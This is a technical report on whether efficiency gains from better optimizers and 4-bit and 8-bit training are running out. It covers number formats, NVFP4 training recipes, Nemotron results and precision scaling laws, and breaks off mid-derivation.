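# Whether efficiency gains from optimizers and low-precision training are running out

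## Number formats, optimizers and how training efficiency is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, which can number in the billions or trillions, to improve its predictions. Developers track a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, and measure the computation used in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. The chip maker NVIDIA, in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), puts a frontier training run at tens to hundreds of yottaflops (one yottaflop is 10^24 operations). Training to a given quality has become more efficient partly because chips now do much of this arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits, and partly because better optimizers, the rules that update the weights,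 help the model learn more from the same text. How much more efficiency either can add depends on how the arithmetic works and on what counts as a saving.

### One training step

A training step starts with the forward pass, in which the model predicts each next token in a batch of text and the software computes the loss. The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse to compute the gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Finally, the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights. AdamW, the standard optimizer, rescales each weight's update separately, while matrix-based optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo transform the update of a whole weight matrix.

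Matrix multiplication makes up nearly all of the two passes, so their cost is easy to estimate. The online textbook How To Scale Your Model, in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, derives the usual rule. In the forward pass each token costs one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size, one for the gradients of the weights and one for the gradients that earlier layers need, which adds four operations. The total is six per weight per token:

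C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The rule ignores attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. Attention uses more compute than the rest of the model only when a sequence is longer than about eight times the model's width, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000.

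The optimizer's own arithmetic adds little overhead to training, though *Turbo-Muon* (2025) puts Muon's typical overhead at 10 to 20 percent when memory limits the batch that each chip can hold. The overhead shrinks with larger batches because an update takes the same amount of computation however much text went into it.

### How a few bits represent a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign s, a few bits hold the exponent e, and the rest hold the mantissa, the fractional digits of a multiplier m that normally lies between 1 and 2:

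x = (−1)^s × m × 2^e

The exponent bits in a floating-point format determine its range, and the mantissa bits determine its precision by setting how many values it has between one power of two and the next.

| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Largest value | Values per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 8,388,608 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 1,024 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 |
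| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 4 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 2 |

BF16, the usual reference for quality, has the same range as FP32 but less precision. With only 8 bits, it is harder to fit enough of both into one format, so *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed two encodings, E4M3 for weights and activations (the intermediate values that pass between layers) and the wider-ranging E5M2 for gradients. E4M3 also uses most of the bit patterns that older conventions reserve for infinity and "not a number" to represent ordinary numbers, which raises its largest value from 240 to 448.

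With four bits there are only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Even these require giving up the special values infinity and "not a number". *Taxonomy of Small Floating-Point Formats* (2025), from the University of Washington's PLSE group, shows that under the older rules those two take the top two places, leaving 3 as the largest usable value. Rounding to so few values is crude, since 2.4 becomes 2, an error of 17 percent, and any magnitude below 0.25 becomes zero. Stochastic rounding instead rounds 2.4 to 3 with 40 percent probability and to 2 otherwise, so the result is right on average.

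The larger difficulty is the grid's narrow range. Its largest value is only twelve times its smallest nonzero value, while the entries of a weight or gradient matrix can differ by far more. If a single scale factor mapped the largest entry in the matrix to 6, every entry smaller than a twenty-fourth of it would round to zero. Current 4-bit formats therefore divide the matrix into short blocks and give each block its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the values in its block. *Is Finer Better?* (2026) describes the procedure. The software divides the largest magnitude in the block by a constant, such as 6, and rounds the result to get the scale. It then divides every value in the block by that scale and rounds to the grid. Multiplying by the scale recovers an approximation of the original values.

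Sharing a scale also reduces computation. When hardware multiplies two blocks element by element and adds up the products, both scales factor out of the sum, as shown by the formula in Islam and Mikaitis (2026), *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic*. The chip works with 4-bit numbers inside the sum and applies the scales once per block.

MXFP4 and NVFP4 use the same eight magnitudes but different scales. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 values a scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4 gives each block of 16 values an E4M3 scale, which can fall between powers of two, and adds one FP32 scale for the whole matrix. If the largest value in a block is 7, the standard MXFP4 rule, which *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) spells out, sets the scale to exactly 1 and clips the 7 to 6, an error of 14 percent. The ideal NVFP4 scale would be 7/6, or about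 1.167. The nearest E4M3 value is 1.125, so the 7 becomes 6.75, an error of under 4 percent. NVFP4 uses more storage, at 4.5 bits per value including scales, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

"Four-bit training" uses four-bit numbers for only part of the computation. In the NVIDIA recipe, the inputs to the three matrix multiplications of most linear layers (one forward, two backward) are in NVFP4, but the products come out in BF16 or FP32, and the optimizer keeps its master copy of the weights in FP32. The master copy needs more precision because updates are tiny. Even in BF16, ordinary rounding would erase any update smaller than about 0.2 percent of the weight. The arithmetic can also differ between implementations of the same format. Islam and Mikaitis point out that the MX specification leaves open the precision of the running sum inside a dot product, and that chip vendors do not document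 it. A draft IEEE standard, which Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff (2026) describe in *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning*, would define operations on scaled blocks and stochastic rounding uniformly, though vendors could still declare approximate implementations.

### Converting loss into compute

Low precision usually makes the loss slightly worse, and a better optimizer makes it slightly better. To compare either effect with a gain in speed, one has to express a difference in loss as a quantity of compute. The standard tool is the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to more than 400 language models, a study known by the name of its flagship model, Chinchilla:

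L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

L is the final loss, and N and D are again parameters and tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model. A sets the size of this loss, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and b do the same for the extra loss from finite data.

The original constants were wrong because the fitting software stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from a published figure and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected law gives a loss of about 1.97. The model's finite size accounts for 0.08 of that loss, finite data for slightly less, and E for the rest, or 92 percent of the total.

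According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the optimal number of parameters N grows with the compute budget C in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)), and the optimal number of training tokens D grows in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). With that split, both reducible terms of the loss fall as C^(−ab/(a+b)), where ab/(a+b) is about 0.178. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gets the same 0.178 from the Chinchilla data. It also reports that neural-network and kernel regressions predict those data better than the formula does, but imply nearly the same optimal split.

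Many comparisons use a simpler rule and treat the whole loss as a power of compute, L ∝ C^(−γ), where γ is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

dC/C = −(1/γ) × dL/L

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, cite estimates of γ as low as 0.05. At that value the multiplier 1/γ is 20, so a 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to about 40 percent of compute under the small-change approximation. Under the exact power law, a run whose loss ends 2 percent too high needs 1.02^20, or about 1.49, times its compute to catch up. A gap that looks like noise on a loss curve can therefore cancel a large part of a speedup.

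The exponent 0.05 applies to the whole loss, and 0.178 to the part above E. If a floor E exists, γ must fall as compute grows, because the reducible part becomes an ever smaller share of the total. On the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, γ is about 0.05 for runs of around 10^20 operations. At Chinchilla's scale, nearly 6 × 10^23, a 2 percent gap in loss equals a quarter of the reducible loss, and closing it would take about 3.5 times the compute. That factor is uncertain, because the standard error on E is 0.03, a fifth of the reducible loss at that point. But the form of the law implies that closing a given percentage gap takes a larger multiple of compute as runs grow, so for frontier runs the 40 percent rule probably understates how much compute a small difference in loss is worth.

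### Operations, speed and steps

A training method can improve efficiency in three ways. It can reach the same loss with fewer operations, perform the same operations faster, or arrange them in fewer sequential steps.

Lower precision mainly makes training faster. Training a model in FP4 instead of BF16 doesn't change the number of parameters or training tokens, so the 6ND compute estimate stays the same, but each multiplication takes less time. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists peak matrix-multiplication rates for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Relative to BF16, 8-bit formats run twice as fast, and 4-bit formats run four times as fast on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. Six-bit formats run no faster than 8-bit ones, so on these chips using fewer bits increases speed only if the hardware has a faster mode for the resulting format. These figures are upper limits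 for matrix multiplications alone, not for a whole training run.

A better optimizer saves operations because the model learns more per token and so needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. This also saves data, which faster arithmetic does not. A better optimizer can also reduce the number of steps, which equals the number of tokens divided by the batch size. For example, training on 10 trillion tokens takes 5 million steps with batches of 2 million tokens, but only 625,000 with batches of 16 million. Steps must run one after another, but many chips can share the work within a batch. A developer with enough chips can therefore finish a run sooner by using fewer, larger steps. Beyond the critical batch size, however, larger batches stop giving a proportional cut in steps. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes AdamW as often reaching this limit at batch sizes where Muon continues to benefit.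 Such an optimizer can shorten a run without reducing the number of operations, and it is easy to misreport that gain as a saving in compute.

A faster number format saves less time if it raises the loss, because the run then needs more operations to reach the same loss. If a format doubles the speed of training but leaves the loss 2 percent higher, then with γ at 0.05 the run needs 1.49 times the operations to make up the difference, and the net speedup in hours is about 1.35. With the 3.5-fold penalty at Chinchilla's scale, the same format would be slower than the one it replaced.

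Forecasts also count gains from number formats and optimizers separately. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, separates hardware efficiency, measured in operations per year per dollar, from software efficiency, the number of "effective" operations that one real operation is worth. By these definitions, faster arithmetic from fewer bits is largely a hardware gain, and an optimizer that needs fewer tokens is a software gain. A better optimizer can spread faster than a new number format because it works on every chip already installed, while the format needs chips that support it.

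### What running out could mean

The claim that efficiency gains are running out can mean that a hard limit is near, that the gains shrink as models grow, or that researchers are finding new ideas more slowly. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Number formats are the clearest case of an efficiency gain with a limit. Precision can be halved from 32 bits to 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so only two halvings remain after 4 bits. If each doubled the speed, together they would make training four times faster. Chip design can change the speedup from each halving, as the GB300's threefold gain from 8 bits to 4 shows, but it cannot add more halvings. Floats also represent fewer useful values as they shrink. UW PLSE find that a float with no mantissa bits can represent only zero and powers of two, that with fewer than two exponent bits the values are evenly spaced and the format is really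 an integer, and that a 1-bit float can represent only zero. Adoption of new formats has also been slow. In *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI identified the training format of 272 notable models and projected that FP8 could become standard by around 2028, with 4-bit training possibly following.

An efficiency gain can shrink with scale even when there is no floor. An optimizer might halve the tokens that a 100-million-parameter model needs but do almost nothing for a model a thousand times larger. Small experiments would then keep producing improvements that frontier developers cannot use. Forecasts can easily miss this. *GATE* represents algorithmic progress as a single number, and Epoch AI lists as a limitation that the model does not capture how improvements vary with the scale of computation.

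In *GATE*, software efficiency S grows at a rate proportional to S^(−φ) × I^λ, where I is research spending and λ sets how strongly spending raises the growth rate. A positive φ represents "fishing out", in which researchers find the easy improvements first and each gain makes the next one harder. With φ = 1, for instance, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate at the same budget. More spending can offset this. The model treats a ceiling on efficiency separately, multiplying the growth rate by a factor that falls to zero as efficiency nears its maximum, and no budget can offset that for long. Either effect could cause a slowdown in published improvements, so a slowdown alone is not enough to tell how much further efficiency can rise.

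## How four-bit training works and where it still fails

A large model trained in 4-bit numbers with rounding alone diverges, meaning its loss climbs and does not recover. Engineers prevent this by adding several corrections around the matrix multiplications and leaving some layers in 16 bits. Because these safeguards reduce the format's speed gain, much of the research is about which ones a large model needs.

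### Three products and six rounded inputs

A linear layer multiplies its input activations X by a weight matrix W. Training it takes three matrix products:

Forward pass: Y = X Wᵀ

Input gradient: dX = dY W

Weight gradient: dW = dYᵀ X

Here dY is the gradient arriving from the next layer, dX is the gradient passed back to the previous layer, and dW is the gradient of the weights. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips run a matrix product at 4-bit speed only if both inputs have 4 bits. The software therefore rounds X and W to 4 bits in the forward pass, dY and W to compute dX, and dY and X to compute dW.

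That makes six rounded inputs from three matrices, and the two rounded copies of a matrix can differ. A block must lie along the dimension that the dot product sums over so that its scale factors out of the sum. The forward pass sums along the rows of W and the backward pass along its columns, so the same weight belongs to a different block, with a different scale, in each pass.

The rest of the model stays in higher precision. The recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* uses BF16 or FP32 for the embeddings, the output layer, normalization and the products inside attention, and FP32 for the accumulated weight gradients. Linear layers still account for most of the computation. Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran nearly all of them in simulated 4-bit arithmetic in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*. This covered 77 percent of the computation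 in an 8-billion-parameter model and 96 percent in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks.

### How one outlier erases its neighbors

Consider a block of four values (real NVFP4 blocks have sixteen):

[24, 0.9, −0.6, 0.3]

The largest value must map to 6, so the scale is 24/6 = 4. Dividing by it gives [6, 0.225, −0.15, 0.075]. The last three are smaller than 0.25 in magnitude, so they round to zero, and multiplying by the scale again gives [24, 0, 0, 0].

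Without the 24, the scale would be 0.9/6 = 0.15. The other three values would become 6, −4 and 2, which are all on the grid, so multiplying by the scale would recover the original values except for any error from rounding the scale.

Losing small values does the most harm in gradients. Rounding to the nearest value pushes similar numbers in the same direction at every step, so the errors accumulate over a long training run instead of canceling.

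### Unbiased rounding and Hadamard transforms

Stochastic rounding removes this bias. The 0.9 in the block above would round to 2 in 45 percent of cases and to 0 in the rest. It also adds noise. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean squared error of 0.0235 for stochastic rounding on normally distributed data, against 0.0090 for rounding to nearest. NVIDIA therefore rounds only gradients stochastically. When its engineers also tried stochastic rounding on the weights or activations of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, training diverged.

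A random Hadamard transform tackles the outlier itself. Before rounding, the software replaces a group of values with scaled sums and differences of all of them. For the example block, one such transform gives

[12.3, 11.1, 12.6, 12.0]

The largest value has fallen from 24 to 12.6, and no value stands out. The "random" part is a set of sign flips applied first, which makes it unlikely that a regular pattern in the data survives the transform. The transform doesn't need to be undone afterwards, because applying it to both inputs of a product leaves the exact result unchanged. If H is the transform, then (AH)(HᵀB) = AB.

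The transform can also backfire, as in this example, where the three small values now exist only as differences between large ones. With 12.6 mapped to 6, rounding to nearest turns all four numbers into 12.6 and loses those differences. Larger groups work better because mixing more values brings their distribution closer to a bell curve. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, groups of 4 raised the loss relative to groups of 16, while groups of 128 lowered it only slightly. NVIDIA applies the transform only to the weight-gradient product, because using it on either of the other two products made the 1.2-billion-parameter model worse.

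MS-EDEN, the method that Panferov and colleagues introduced, combines the two ideas and avoids most of the noise:

1. Apply a random Hadamard transform to groups of 128 values.
2. Round the transformed values to NVFP4 with ordinary nearest rounding.
3. For each block of 16, compute a correction factor S = ⟨x, x⟩ / ⟨x, x̂⟩, where x is the transformed block, x̂ is its rounded version, and the brackets denote a dot product. If rounding shrank the block overall, S is above 1.
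4. Multiply the block's scale by S and round the new scale stochastically.

The last step is necessary because S typically lies between 0.94 and 1.06, while neighboring 8-bit scales can differ by 6 percent or more. Stochastic rounding preserves S on average. Because only the 8-bit scales are rounded stochastically, the error is 0.0094, almost as low as with nearest rounding. In training runs of up to 1.9 billion parameters and 38 billion tokens, this method and a better forward pass cut the loss gap to BF16 by roughly 15 to 25 percent compared with earlier NVFP4 methods.

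### Which values share a scale

The two copies of W can also round the same weight differently. A weight of 0.9 might become zero in the forward pass, where it shares a row block with a 24, but stay nonzero in the backward pass, where it shares a column block with small weights. The gradients are then computed for a slightly different network from the one used in the forward pass.

NVIDIA's solution is two-dimensional scaling, which gives each 16-by-16 tile of weights a single scale. Transposing the matrix moves each tile but keeps the same weights in it, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. Rahimifar, Darabi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization*, consider the mismatch between passes a main cause of instability and use 32-by-32 tiles for weights. After 100 billion tokens of simulated 4-bit training, the loss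 gap was 1.1 percent for a 1-billion-parameter model, 0.9 percent for a 7-billion one and 0.8 percent for a 30-billion mixture-of-experts model. They also tried 8-bit numbers for part of attention, expecting better stability, but the gap grew in all three models.

Tiles increase rounding error because one outlier sets the scale for 256 weights instead of 16. Panferov and colleagues found that the error rose from 0.0090 to 0.0124. The alternative is to keep one-dimensional blocks and round the weights twice, making the backward copy from the rounded forward copy so that the two stay close. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, made this change to NVIDIA's recipe on a 30-billion-parameter model, and the loss improved. Some consistency between the forward and backward passes seems to help, but it does not require tiles.

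A further gain comes from the choice of scale within a block. When the largest value maps to 6, the next value down on the grid is 4, so nothing between 67 and 100 percent of the maximum can be stored accurately. Cook, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Four Over Six*, found that rounding in this gap did much of the damage when they converted a trained model to NVFP4. Their method also tries mapping the largest value to 4. For the block [10, 20, 30, 40], the two options work out as follows:

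| Largest value maps to | Scale | Values after rounding | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.5 | 9.75, 19.5, 26, 39 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 10 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0 |

For [15, 30, 120, 180], mapping to 6 is exact and mapping to 4 is much worse, so the software computes both versions of every block and keeps the one with the smaller squared error. This adds less than 15 percent overhead to the rounding step. Panferov and colleagues point out that choosing the version with the smaller error introduces a bias, even if each version is unbiased. They use the method only in the forward pass, where low error matters more than avoiding bias.

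### Layers that stay in BF16

Even with these corrections, some layers do not train well in 4 bits. In NVIDIA's tests on the 1.2-billion-parameter model, training became stable when the last four blocks (groups of layers) stayed in BF16. Keeping the first four in BF16 instead did not help. Rounding errors in the weight gradients were larger in the last layers, and NVIDIA concludes that these layers need more range and precision than 4 bits provide.

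For its 12-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA kept the first two and last eight of 62 blocks in BF16, or 16 percent of the linear layers. This was cautious, since training also remained stable with only the last four blocks in BF16. Because BF16 arithmetic is several times slower than four-bit arithmetic, even a small share of layers kept in BF16 takes up a noticeable part of the training time.

### The 12-billion-parameter run

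*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports the main test of this recipe. NVIDIA trained the same model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The model is a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens.

The NVFP4 loss stayed less than 1 percent above the FP8 loss for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly above 1.5 percent at the end, as the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) decayed over the last 20 percent of training. The benchmark scores were mixed:

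| Benchmark | Subject | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general knowledge | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| MGSM | Multilingual mathematics | 81.87 | 85.53 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 59.11 | 55.91 |
| Winogrande | Commonsense reasoning | 80.58 | 78.77 |

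NVIDIA describes the accuracies as comparable and suspects noise in the programming results, where the NVFP4 model's average is 4.8 percent below the FP8 model's. Noise is a plausible explanation, because when Agrusa and colleagues trained two other models three times each with the same NVFP4 recipe, their programming averages varied by about 6 percent between repeats. But the same noise means that these benchmarks could easily miss a real loss of quality. Final training loss is far more sensitive. It varied by only 0.03 to 0.06 percent between repeats, so a 1.5 percent gap in loss is real. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, closing that gap would take about 35 percent more compute.

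A smaller experiment in the same paper measured how much extra training it takes to close a loss gap. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and found that the loss was about 1.5 percent higher with NVFP4 and 2.5 percent higher with MXFP4 than with BF16. MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. The exponent of 0.05 would have predicted only about 22 percent more compute for that difference, although adding tokens without also enlarging the model is not the most compute-efficient way to lower the loss.

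Developers can close most of the loss gap with FP8 by switching to higher precision late in training. When NVIDIA switched the 12-billion-parameter run to BF16 for the last 18 percent of training, the loss matched the FP8 baseline. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap from 1.5 to 0.5 percent, with 6 percent of the run's total computation in higher precision. Most of the gap in this model therefore came from rounding in the forward pass, even though much of the recipe protects the gradients.

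### Results at a trillion tokens

Many of the newer methods had worked only in small models and short runs. Agrusa and colleagues, a team from NVIDIA, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat AI, tested them together on two larger models, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. One was an 8-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The other was a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token.

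The combined recipe, Mosaic NVFP4, uses one-dimensional weight blocks, Hadamard transforms over 128 values in both backward products, MS-EDEN for gradients, and Four Over Six for weights and activations. The last 15 percent of the network stays in BF16. The final training-loss gap to BF16 was just under 1.2 percent for the dense model and just under 0.81 percent for the mixture-of-experts model, which is 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller, respectively, than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. These improvements are much larger than the variation between repeated runs, but the benchmark scores moved in both directions, mostly within the noise.

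The improved recipe still needed some layers in BF16. When Agrusa and colleagues put every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. A close variant without any BF16 layers had trained stably in the much smaller *Quartet II* experiments. Agrusa and colleagues conclude that the last layers need values that 4 bits cannot represent, and that reducing rounding error elsewhere does not solve this. With those layers in BF16, different ways of rounding the backward pass gave almost the same results in their tests.

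Short experiments can also lead researchers to pick the wrong recipe. The ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better early on. Taghian and colleagues stopped at 50 billion tokens and Rahimifar and colleagues at 100 billion, both short of the point where the fully quantized 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Their runs show that 4-bit training can start well without BF16 layers, but do not rule out a later failure.

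### Instability in 8-bit block formats

Training can fail in 8 bits too. Anand and Su (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, trained nearly a thousand language models with 8-bit and similar block formats, using between 2 × 10^17 and 5 × 10^19 operations each. Training eventually became unstable with every combination of formats, especially in larger models that trained for longer. In nearly all cases, the gradients grew out of control before the loss spiked.

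They traced part of the problem to layer normalization, which rescales activations using learned weights that tend to cluster near 1. Suppose a block contains 0.90, 0.93 and 0.97. MXFP8 would normally divide these values by a power-of-two scale of 1/512, giving about 461, 476 and 497. The largest value E4M3 can represent is 448, so all three become 448, which converts back to 0.875, and the differences between them are lost.

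Either keeping activations in BF16 or rounding only in the forward pass made the language models stable. In a small synthetic network that reliably failed around step 5,100, switching to FP32 at step 4,500 prevented the failure, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it. Raising the scale by one power of two to avoid the overflow had little effect, so clipping cannot be the whole explanation.

Production recipes avoid the weakness that Anand and Su identified. NVIDIA leaves normalization in higher precision and rounds MX scales up so that no value exceeds the limit. Its FP8 baseline for the 12-billion-parameter model finished without diverging, although it used more than ten thousand times the computation of Anand and Su's largest run. However, that baseline used FP32 scales rather than MXFP8's power-of-two scales. The failures in Anand and Su's experiments are better evidence against rounding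 everything in a model than against 8-bit training itself.

### Formats with a wider range

Another approach is to change the number format so that it needs fewer corrections. The E4M3 block scales in NVFP4 reserve one bit for a sign, although a scale is never negative. The UE5M3 format uses that bit as a fifth exponent bit. This raises the largest possible scale from 448 to 61,440 and makes the smallest nonzero scale 256 times smaller, without losing precision or changing the 4-bit values.

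The extra range leaves room for values to grow between updates of the scale for the whole matrix. Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026), in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, updated that scale only once every 50 steps and dropped both the Hadamard transform and the BF16 blocks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 188.7 billion tokens and measured the loss on held-out text, with 4-bit arithmetic in the evaluation as well:

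| Format | Hadamard transform and BF16 blocks | Held-out loss | Gap to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | Not applicable | 2.278 | – |
| UE5M3 scales | Yes | 2.304 | 1.1% |
| UE5M3 scales | No | 2.322 | 1.9% |
| NVFP4 | Yes | 2.326 | 2.1% |
| NVFP4 | No | 2.455 | 7.7% |

Without the safeguards, the loss spiked repeatedly in NVFP4 training but stayed smooth in the UE5M3 run. Dropping the safeguards also made the forward and backward passes 21 percent faster on an actual NVFP4 chip. But even with UE5M3 scales, the safeguards reduced the loss.

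The comparison between the two formats is less certain. Hu and colleagues ran each setup once and simulated UE5M3 in software because their chips do not support it. They had to resume the standard NVFP4 run halfway, with the data order restarted, and its final training loss was 3.6 percent higher than that of the BF16 run. NVIDIA reported a gap of about 1.5 percent for the same architecture on a longer run, so the NVFP4 baseline may be unusually weak. The experiment also ended more than 100 billion tokens before the point where Agrusa and colleagues' fully quantized model failed.

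Huawei's HiFloat4 goes further and changes both the scales and the 4-bit values. It covers blocks of 64 values with three levels of scaling, and uses 4.5 bits per value in total, the same as NVFP4. In simulated training on 50 billion tokens, Taghian and colleagues found these loss gaps with the best set of corrections for each format:

| Model | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | HiFloat4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B dense | 1.75% | 1.26% | 1.25% |
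| 8B dense | 1.44% | 0.99% | 0.85% |
| 30B mixture-of-experts | 1.55% | 0.99% | 0.88% |

The differences between HiFloat4 and NVFP4 are too small to separate from chance, since only the 1-billion-parameter model had repeated runs. The formats differ more clearly in how much correction they need. HiFloat4 reached a gap of 1.55 percent on that model with no corrections. NVFP4 diverged without its FP32 scale for the whole matrix, whatever else Taghian and colleagues added, though that scale is a standard part of the format. Stochastic rounding helped NVFP4 but made HiFloat4 much worse, so a recipe developed for one format may not suit another.

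### Models pretrained in four bits

NVIDIA has used 4-bit pretraining for released models. In a white paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it said that it trained the two larger models in that family, Super and Ultra, with NVFP4.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the final model used the NVFP4 recipe throughout pretraining. NVIDIA also tested switching to MXFP8 late in training, from 19 trillion to 20.6 trillion tokens. The loss improved but benchmark accuracy did not, so NVIDIA stayed with NVFP4. Developers who judge a model by its benchmarks may accept a small gap in loss, even if closing it would take a lot of compute.

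The larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA pretrained it in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens and released it on June 4, 2026. Counting only the parameters in use, pretraining took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, nine times as many as the 12-billion-parameter test. Most linear layers used NVFP4 for weights, activations and gradients, according to the model card (NVIDIA, 2026).

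A model released in 4 bits may not have been trained in 4 bits, because developers can also round a finished model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), for example, compares BF16 and NVFP4 versions of Super 3.5. Both solve 52.2 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the NVFP4 version scores 22.1 percent and the BF16 version 24.4 percent. These results show how much accuracy the model loses when it runs in 4 bits, not how much it would lose from being trained that way.

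*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) provides some direct evidence about Ultra's training. NVIDIA split branches off the NVFP4 run after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued them in BF16. After 74 billion more tokens, the loss gap between NVFP4 and BF16 was 0.33 percent for the first branch, 0.34 for the second and 0.03 for the third. These gaps are much smaller than the 0.8 to 1.5 percent in the controlled comparisons, but they measure only what a late switch to BF16 would gain. Each branch inherited weights from trillions of tokens of 4-bit training, so a model trained in BF16 from the start could still have reached a lower loss.

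## How many bits are best for a fixed compute budget

Training in fewer bits raises the loss, but each operation takes less compute, so a developer can train a larger model or use more text on the same budget. The best precision for a given budget is the one that gives the lowest loss after the saved compute is used this way. Researchers have estimated it by adding precision to the scaling law. In 2024 they estimated 7 to 8 bits, and by 2025 a better rounding method could make 4 bits the better choice under some conditions.

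### Rounding as lost parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that a model trained with rounded numbers performs like a smaller model trained without rounding. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of parameters N with a smaller "effective" number:

L = A/(N × f(P))^a + B/D^b + E

f(P) = (1 − e^(−P/g))^3

P is the number of bits, and f(P) is the fraction of the parameters that remain effective. The constant g sets how sensitive the model is to losing bits. The formula has a cube because the team rounded three things (the weights, the activations, and attention's keys and values), and rounding each one multiplies the effective parameter count by its own factor.

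The law was fitted to 465 training runs with 30 million to 220 million parameters and up to 26 billion tokens. The runs used integer formats, whose values are evenly spaced, and rounded numbers only in the forward pass.

The three parts of the model have different fitted values of g, with an average of 1.95. Each also has an offset n, which turns the exponential into e^(−P/g + n). Kumar and colleagues left the offsets out of the formula in their main text to keep it readable, but they change the results a great deal:

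| Bits | f(P), simplified formula with g = 1.95 | f(P), with the fitted offsets | Effective parameters × tokens per unit of compute, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.26 | no valid value | – |

In the last column, which uses the offsets, going from 16 bits to 12 removes less than 3 percent of the effective parameters, while going from 5 bits to 4 removes more than half of what remains. At 2 bits the formula stops working because the factors for activations and attention turn negative. In actual training, runs with activations or attention in 3 bits already diverged often, and the team left them out of the fit.

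Most of the damage at 4 bits comes from activations, whose factor is 0.33, compared with 0.70 for weights and 0.83 for attention. One reason is that Kumar and colleagues gave each activation matrix a single scale instead of one per block. But activations were still more sensitive than weights when both used the same kind of scaling, so the coarse scale explains only part of the difference.

### Why the budget drops out

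To find the best precision, Kumar and colleagues assumed that cost is proportional to the number of bits, so that an 8-bit run costs half as much as the same run in 16 bits:

C = (6/16) × N × D × P

The effective parameter count is N_eff = N × f(P). Substituting N = N_eff/f(P) into the cost and rearranging gives

N_eff × D = (16/6) × C × f(P)/P

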